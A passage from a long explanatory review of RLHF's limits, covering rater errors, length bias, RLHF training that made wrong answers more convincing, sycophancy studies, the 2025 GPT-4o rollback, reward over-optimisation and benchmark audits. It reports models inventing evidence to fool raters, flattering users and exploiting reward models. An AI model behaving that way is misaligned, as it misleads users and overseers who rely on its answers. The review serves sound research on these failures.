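There is some evidence that raters make the same errors as each other. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether computer programs were correct. The raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the programs' actual correctness (0.49).

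Agreement also depends on which type of error people are looking for. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the workers reached 0.94 on whether an answer refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes more work to find.

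A separate group rated the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered these ratings most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered them much less. A reward model fitted to such ratings would learn to penalize refusals before false statements, which may be one reason some models rarely abstain.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They then compared their own checks on samples of the answers with the crowdworkers' checks.

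| Answers marked as containing a factual error | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary style | 4.3 per cent | 20.3 per cent |
| Assertive style | 2.2 per cent | 24.6 per cent |
| Cautious style | 7.1 per cent | 12.5 per cent |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them, less than a tenth of the number experts found, even though they had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. If a rater notices only one invented reference in ten, invented references win nine comparisons out of ten, so the 60 per cent in the worked case looks generous for crowdworkers.

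The "experts" were the paper's three authors, who knew what they were testing for. The table also leaves out refusals, which made up 24 per cent of the cautious answers. Cautious answers were also often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap in the assertive row is still too large for these problems to explain. It is good evidence that careful, knowledgeable raters find errors that crowdworkers miss, although the study didn't train a model on the experts' judgements.

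Hosking and colleagues included Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, which sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

### Longer answers

Length is easier to measure than tone, so researchers can calculate how much of a reward model's score comes from length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models on three sets of comparisons. In the first, WebGPT, human labellers judged long answers to questions. The second used votes on a technical forum, and the third consisted of conversations in which a model wrote both the better and the worse answer on request.

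Training made answers longer in all three cases, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens. To check whether the answers had improved in any other way, Singhal and colleagues grouped them by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each group. If training had improved the content, answers of the same length should have scored higher than before.

On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 points, but only 0.02 points of that gain, about 2 per cent, came from higher scores among answers of similar length. The share was 27 per cent for the synthetic conversations and 53 per cent for the forum answers, where the starting model was already writing close to the maximum length.

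Researchers replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. AI judges, used in place of human raters, compared the resulting answers with the starting model's. They preferred the length-trained model's answers 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58 per cent for normal RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length-trained model did slightly better than normal RLHF.

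The length-only answers on WebGPT averaged just 118 tokens, and picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of the time, so the judges weren't just rewarding length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by steering the policy away from padding and repetition. Whatever the explanation, a developer can't conclude from a better win rate that the model learned what the raters cared about.

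Raters can be right to prefer a longer answer, since it may contain more of what the user needs. Hosking and colleagues found that raters liked longer answers until the text began to repeat itself.

Correcting a reward model's bias towards longer answers was harder than detecting it. One method balances the training comparisons so that the preferred answer is shorter as often as it is longer. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation between score and length, which had been 0.72. But the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, where random guessing would get 50. Data augmentation, which adds training pairs, worked better, halving the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy.

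Other corrections change how the policy trains. Rescaling the reward kept WebGPT answers to 128 tokens, and the AI judges liked them about as much as the 230-token ones. On the synthetic conversations, however, the same correction lost to normal RLHF 59 per cent of the time. Penalizing length directly made training fail completely on two of the three datasets. These corrections shortened answers, sometimes without making the judges like them much less, but nobody checked whether the shorter answers were more accurate.

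### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

These studies show what sways raters and reward models. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on the judgments of such raters and reward models produces a model that fools people more often, using two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

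Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about these passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. For programming they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

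| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval by raters | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9 → 58.5 per cent | 40.8 → 48.2 per cent | 31.3 → 45.7 per cent |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0 → 65.1 per cent | 46.7 → 70.2 per cent | 29.6 → 47.9 per cent |

The model's true accuracy barely changed. After it was trained with the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy.

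The last row counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The raters' comments help to explain the difference. Before RLHF, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and then defended the other. Afterwards, the evidence it invented was relevant, and one rater cited its made-up economic statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The model's attempt at the same problem before RLHF passed 58 per cent of the full set but often failed the rater's first test.

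As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than it had with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Objections to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading models had hardly any chance of learning to answer correctly. The software cut each passage off after 482 tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

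When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. They then fixed the problems for the version with the general reward by supplying the whole passage, switching to a newer Llama model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during RLHF, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

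When the new model was given the old, shortened passages, its accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as its reward rose. So the original result depended on the choice of model as well as on the missing text.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They wrote that common training software truncates text, and that developers with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same limits. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long source. The critics answered that the paper mentioned neither choice, although it presented its training as standard practice.

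The critics are right that the reading task doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF makes a model misleading, because a competent developer would let the model read the passage. But the task does represent quite well a narrower situation, where neither the model nor the reward model has the evidence. An invented citation is an example if the model never learned of a suitable article and the reward model can't look one up.

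The programming result is more credible. Truncation affected about a third of the problems, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from an automatic test used in place of human judgement. The rerun had no human raters either, so it doesn't show whether the 72 per cent model was also more convincing on the questions it still got wrong.

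### More time and better tools for raters

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits, so their study doesn't show how many errors a few more minutes would have prevented. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people working without a limit, which suggests that time helps when several people use it. The experiment on summaries cited by Casper and colleagues showed that more time isn't a complete remedy.

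Models can also help raters. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used questions from the same reading dataset, but their human judges couldn't read the passage. The judges got 60 per cent of the questions right without help, and 88 per cent when two models argued for opposite answers using quotations that software had checked against the text. The judges didn't have to spend time searching through 5,000 tokens, and each model could support its answer by pointing out the other's mistakes.

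OpenAI tried a simpler form of help the same year, with a model that wrote critiques of code for raters to consult. Raters who had the critiques outperformed unaided ones about 60 per cent of the time. Both experiments improved raters' judgements, but neither trained an assistant on those judgements to see whether it made fewer errors. Wen and colleagues add that most research on assisted raters hasn't tested subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here.

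### Agreeing with the user

Raters can also favour an answer because it tells users what they already believe. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, some apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.

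To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters favoured truthful answers too.

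Selecting answers with the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. To counter the sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues added text to the reward model's input in which the user explicitly asked for a truthful answer. When they sampled many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, this version picked more truthful answers than the original. The reward model had evidently learned something about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

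In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) doubt that raters are the main cause of inappropriate agreement with users. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so the researchers had a model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

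They applied this to three public datasets. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Raters often favoured agreement when the user was right. On wrong moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

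Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. Their figures are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues, who also found a modest effect. But a modest preference can still have a large effect after training. When one answer in an Anthropic comparison agreed with the user more than the other, it won 59 per cent of the time. If the answers differed in no other way, the reward model would score the more agreeable one 0.35 points higher. A policy that started out agreeing half the time would, after ideal training, agree 67 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 97 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Real answers differ in many other ways, so these figures show only how strong the amplification could be.

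The differences between datasets suggest that a developer can reduce the problem by choosing raters and instructions carefully. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often the data reward agreement with false claims, then reweighting the data before training. They haven't yet shown that a model trained on reweighted data is less sycophantic.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem publicly in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including newer data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

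OpenAI's automatic tests before the release generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and several were uneasy about its tone. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' vague concerns against the good results and released the new version.

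The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the model praising poor ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

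In an explanation published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the changes together had probably weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Thumbs-up data can favour agreeable answers, and the company thought this had likely amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs-up signal contributed remains unknown.

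Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people in this way, but they distinguish users' feedback from paid annotators' judgements. A user who asks about her own business plan has a stake in the answer that a paid rater reading the same exchange lacks. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, whose voters are real users, fits that distinction. Users are also poor at spotting errors, as Zhou and colleagues found when participants in their study accepted wrong answers.

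OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

### Sycophancy in models of 2025 and 2026

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On OpenAI's own test, the rate of sycophancy fell from 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o to 5.2 per cent for the standard GPT-5 model and 4.0 per cent for the version that reasons at length. In early samples of real conversations, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. This targeted repair succeeded by the company's own measurements, which outsiders can't repeat.

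Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers and then made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy as a result.

In 2025, an independent study by Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did when responding to personal dilemmas. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who optimises for satisfaction or return visits would therefore reward sycophancy even without using paid raters.

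Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised the rate, even when the persona belonged to someone else, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a general effect.

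The messages were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often these models flatter people in ordinary use. But they suggest that a developer who tests a model only in new conversations, with memory turned off, will underestimate how readily it agrees with regular users.

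## What further rounds of feedback add to benchmark scores

The critics of early 2023 expected each further round of feedback to add less than the one before. Whether they were right depends on what "more feedback" means. Raters can make more comparisons or spread the same number over more prompts. The developer can also fit a larger reward model, sample more answers per prompt during reinforcement learning, train for longer, or start from a larger policy. A benchmark score that has stopped improving with one of these changes may still improve with another.

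### More comparisons

Reward models improve slowly as the number of comparisons grows. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), on how Anthropic trained its early assistants, found that each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by roughly the same amount. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of 1.1 per cent per doubling, up to 65,000 comparisons. At that rate, a 5 per cent rise takes more than 20 times as much data.

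The rate of improvement also varies by dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tested four datasets of between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons, and the larger reward models gained less from each doubling of the data. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference. The 1,000 comparisons assumed earlier for each repair would probably be too few on their own, which is another reason to mix them with the old ones.

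Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) cover a wider range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers, and trained much smaller reward models on the results. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used each small model to pick the best from batches of various sizes, and scored the picks with the large model. The highest score across batch sizes grew with the number of comparisons $M$ roughly as $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants.

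They explain this curve by treating the quality of answers as normally distributed. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers, and nobody has learned anything about the rest. The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9, so looking through many more answers turns up only slightly better ones. Aouad and colleagues prove the limit

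$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in true quality, $\sigma$ the spread of quality among answers, $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Because the formula takes the smaller of two terms, extra comparisons add nothing to the gain when the policy has barely moved from the starting model, nor does extra training when there are too few comparisons.

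The table applies the fitted curve to the labelling rates used earlier, ten minutes per comparison at 40 dollars an hour.

| Comparisons | Total labelling cost | Gain, if the first tenfold increase adds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 6,000 | 40,000 dollars | 100 |
| 6,000 to 60,000 | 400,000 dollars | 87 |
| 60,000 to 600,000 | 4 million dollars | 79 |
| 600,000 to 6 million | 40 million dollars | 72 |

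The last row and part of the one above it go beyond the range that Aouad and colleagues tested. On this curve the gains never stop, but each step costs ten times as much as the one before and adds a little less. The critics were right that improvement gets expensive, but wrong if they meant that it eventually stops.

The exact shape of the curve matters little, since for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and both fitted far better than a straight line. The trend also held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. It is less clear whether the trend applies to human raters, since a model made all the judgements, or to reinforcement learning, since the small models only chose among existing answers. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons on each. Their curve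 therefore combines the effect of more judgements with that of a wider variety of prompts.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared the effect of adding questions with that of adding solutions per question. They trained reward models on solutions to mathematics questions, using up to 11,000 questions and up to 40 solutions to each. A training set of 55,000 solutions, for example, could contain five for every question or 40 for an eighth of the questions. For training sets of equal size, more questions consistently worked better than more solutions per question. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong and weren't human preferences, but the result still gives a developer with a fixed labelling budget good reason to spread it over many prompts.

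### What the trained model gains

A better reward model is useful only if the policy also improves. Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI trained more than 20 models, using policies and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. The table shows their results for a 9-billion-parameter policy. MATH and GSM8K test mathematics, GPQA tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

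| Per cent correct | Before RLHF | 9B reward model, 4 answers per prompt | 9B, 16 answers | 32B reward model, 4 answers | 32B, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 32.6 | 33.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 69.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 53.6 |

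With the smaller reward model and 4 answers per prompt, the average benchmark score rose by 1.6 points. Sampling 16 answers instead of 4 added another 0.7 points, while using the larger reward model with 4 answers added 1.2. With the larger reward model, going from 4 to 16 answers added only 0.1. The largest improvements usually came between 1 and 4 answers per prompt, and Hou and colleagues recommend stopping at 4 or 8. Replacing the reinforcement learning algorithm with a popular alternative made almost no difference.

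Not all of these gains come from human feedback. About 60 per cent of the data concerned mathematics and code, where the reward model learned from labels that marked answers as correct or incorrect. But on AlignBench, which Hou and colleagues used to measure general preferences without the mathematics and reasoning questions, the smaller reward model did better than the larger one, and scores fell noticeably with 16 answers per prompt. They suspect that the larger model had fitted the noise in people's judgements. The part of the reward that came from human preferences therefore benefited least from scaling up.

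Longer training also added little to benchmark scores. The researchers collected more than 200,000 prompts and tested the policy at intervals as it trained on them. MATH and LiveCodeBench scores rose quickly at first and then almost stopped rising, while the reward kept climbing.

At that point, using the reward model to pick the best of several answers from the untrained policy raised accuracy considerably more than reinforcement learning did with the same number of answers. The policy was failing to learn everything that the reward model could recognise, and more comparisons would not necessarily have fixed that.

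With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA fell from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for the 200-billion-parameter one. Some drop is natural, because a better model has fewer errors left to correct. The 9-billion model averaged 32 per cent on these tests before RLHF, so it lost about 6.5 per cent of its errors. The largest policy would have had to start at about 71 per cent to lose the same share, which is improbably high for a 2024 model on these tests, so having fewer errors to correct probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A developer who moves to a bigger base model can therefore expect a smaller benefit from the old reward model, and may need a stronger one.

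### Over-optimisation

Hou and colleagues saw the reward rise while test scores stayed level. With enough further training, true quality can fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. It happens because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly, such as answers that are longer but no better.

Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. Scoring an answer with the gold model took almost no effort, so they could track both the reward that the policy was trained to maximise and the quality that this reward was supposed to represent.

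Under reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}]}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $R$ is the gain over that model. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors count against it as the policy moves away. This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty, for which the same letter is customary.

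To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

The gain falls back to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, at $e$ (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, quality peaks near $d = 20$ and the gain is gone by about $d = 55$.

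| Distance $d$ | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 | −0.1 |

The policy makes 60 per cent of its gain in the first quarter of the distance to the peak. Gao and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A developer who plots quality against training time should therefore see a steep rise followed by a long, nearly flat stretch, even if the training is working properly.

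Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from a distance of 20 to 55 and more than doubles the gain there. More comparisons also raised true quality and reduced over-optimisation, although Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the effect of data quantity. The larger of their two policies gained less than the smaller, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

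Results from choosing the best of $n$ answers, without reinforcement learning, followed a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues settled on that formula using data for $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at $n = 60{,}000$.

In these experiments, a KL penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve without raising the peak, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. A developer can limit the damage by saving copies of the model during training, having people compare the copies' answers, and keeping the best copy.

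Over-optimisation may be worse in practice than it looks with the gold model, which judged consistently and was right by definition. Human raters can prefer an answer that only looks right, and Gao and colleagues call this extra source of error the main limitation of their work. The peak in their curve marks the point where raters would be most satisfied. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, raters' approval rose while the model's accuracy barely changed, so a developer who stops when approval peaks may already have trained for too long.

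### New comparisons on new answers

The curve describes optimisation against a single reward model, but developers usually collect new comparisons and fit a new one before the policy has gone too far. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to a total distance $d$ divided equally among $k$ rounds:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

In the example with $d = 20$, the gain is 5.0 after one round, 8.5 after two, 12.0 after four and 15.4 after eight. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 3.5, so the second round adds far more than the eighth.

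If every round instead covered the full distance of 20, each would add 5.0 and the gains would never shrink, because the formula assumes that each new reward model is as good for its round as the first one was. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, and the critics would dispute it.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted people's choices less accurately when both answers already scored highly. Two good answers are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them. They therefore expected diminishing returns once a policy was doing well, and saw this as a reason to collect fresh comparisons on its latest answers. They did so about once a week, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting models. An experiment that kept the amount of data the same also supported using fresh data, which suggests that a developer can gain from replacing old comparisons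 without buying more.

Gains from feedback can also level off at different times for different faults. Bai and colleagues trained one model to be both helpful and harmless, and concluded that it was over-optimised for harmlessness but probably still under-optimised for helpfulness. In the conversations meant to provoke harmful replies, raters had picked the *more* harmful of two answers, so the data held few examples of a really good response. Another round of harmlessness training could make such a model worse, while more helpfulness training might still improve it.

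### When five million more prompts didn't help

A developer can keep an existing reward model and train the policy on more prompts without collecting new comparisons, but this may not improve performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added five million prompts, mostly from open sources, to an initial set of one million. The extra prompts did not improve overall performance, which peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

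This happened because the reward model overrated certain patterns of wording. It compared each answer with a reference, and a score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. On about 90 per cent of the new prompts, the policy's answers scored above 0.5. When the researchers read these answers, they found that many were worse than the reference but contained the overrated wording. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores. The answers also became less varied during training, which left the policy with fewer alternatives to learn from.

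Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, after adjusting the scores for subject. They also trained first on programming and mathematics, where the reward was harder to exploit, and added other tasks later. On their harder test set, a model with about 25 billion parameters scored 25.1 instead of 23.9, and one with about 150 billion scored 35.4 instead of 34.0. Human evaluators' overall score for the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Most of the larger model's improvement came from selecting prompts, and changing the task order added only 0.3 points overall.

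Performance fell when the researchers kept a fifth or half of the new prompts instead of a tenth. A developer who tried only the larger amounts might have concluded that the method had reached its limit, although a well-chosen tenth of those prompts still helped.

The type of reward also affected when performance peaked. Scores improved for about 2,100 steps on tasks where a reward model judged responses without a known correct answer, and for about 2,800 steps on tasks judged against a known answer. Scores on tasks with automatic checks kept improving throughout.

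Shen and colleagues also report that RLHF did only about as well as sampling five answers from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. A developer can try this sampling before doing any reinforcement learning. If the chosen answers are no better than average ones, the reward model probably isn't good enough to train on.

### The alignment tax

Training on feedback can lower scores on tasks it wasn't meant to change, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Mixing pretraining updates into InstructGPT's training reduced the tax but did not remove it. Ouyang and colleagues' resulting model beat GPT-3 on common-sense completion but still trailed it on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

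Larger models may not lose accuracy from RLHF. Bai and colleagues compared models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, with and without it. The small models lost accuracy on a range of standard tests. With RLHF, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also included worked examples. This suggests that feedback taught them to understand what a question was asking for, which worked examples would also have shown them, and added little knowledge.

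This seems to conflict with the finding of Hou and colleagues that larger policies gain less. But Bai and colleagues started from models that had not been through ordinary supervised fine-tuning, while the policies in *Does RLHF Scale?* had already learned to answer questions through such training. In the table of results for the 9-billion-parameter model, the MMLU score fell by 2 points with the larger reward model and 16 answers per prompt, even though that setting had the highest average score.

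### Why a benchmark score has stopped rising

Benchmark scores can level off for reasons that call for opposite decisions, so a developer should find the cause before paying for another round of feedback. Checking the benchmark first makes sense because it costs much less than collecting comparisons.

A change in a benchmark score may be too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert reports that scores from repeated runs of the same model have a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.25 on MATH. To detect a one-point gain with reasonable confidence, a developer would need to run the old and new models about 18 times each on GPQA, but only once each on MATH. The 9-billion-parameter model's 3.2-point rise on MATH is therefore much larger than the variation between runs, while its 2.3-point rise on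 GPQA could be partly due to chance. Feedback can also change how a model phrases its answers, and software that looks for a fixed phrase may then mark correct answers as wrong. Reading a few dozen of the answers marked wrong will reveal this.

A benchmark may also be near its ceiling. Lambert notes that most tests level off at 90 to 95 per cent because some of their official answers are wrong. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set written by experts to be extremely hard, asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but laboratories have only ever made a few atoms of it, and it is probably a reactive solid. Suppose 8 per cent of a benchmark's official answers are wrong and a model scores 88 per cent. The model's real errors account for only 4 points, so halving them would raise the score to just 90.

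The questions that models fail can also include many faulty ones. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16 per cent of the whole set. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems, so a rising score on this benchmark didn't necessarily mean better programming. A developer can check for faulty questions by having an expert review a sample of those the model repeatedly fails.

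If the benchmark is sound, the developer should next compare the reward with fresh human judgements of saved copies of the model. When the reward rises and the judgements stay level or fall, the policy is exploiting the reward model. The developer should then go back to an earlier copy and collect comparisons on the kind of answer the reward model overrated. Bai and colleagues used a test that needs no new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one of the two models. The models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. The test can miss errors that both halves share, such as raters' general preference for confident prose.

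When the reward has also stopped rising, the policy may have little left to learn from its current training signal. Reinforcement learning works by comparing a policy's better answers with its worse ones, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all the sampled answers get the same score. The developer can sample 16 answers to each training prompt and compare their quality and scores. If nearly all the answers are good, the policy needs harder prompts. If they vary in quality but the reward model scores them alike, new comparisons between such answers would help. If the reward model reliably scores the good answers higher but the policy doesn't learn from them, the problem is in the reinforcement learning, and more human judgements won't fix it.

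The benchmark may also not measure the fault that the developer fixed. None of the five tests in the table requires a source, so a model could stop inventing articles about naps without gaining a point on any of them. It could even lose points by guessing less, because some guesses are right. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between benchmarks and ordinary use. Classification and question answering, which public benchmarks mostly tested at the time, made up about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

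## Replacing human judgement with AI feedback or automatic checks

If a model has stopped improving because raters miss its errors, or because good comparisons cost too much, the developer can have another language model compare the answers or a program check them. Both cost far less per answer than human raters, but each makes mistakes of its own.

### Judging by written principles

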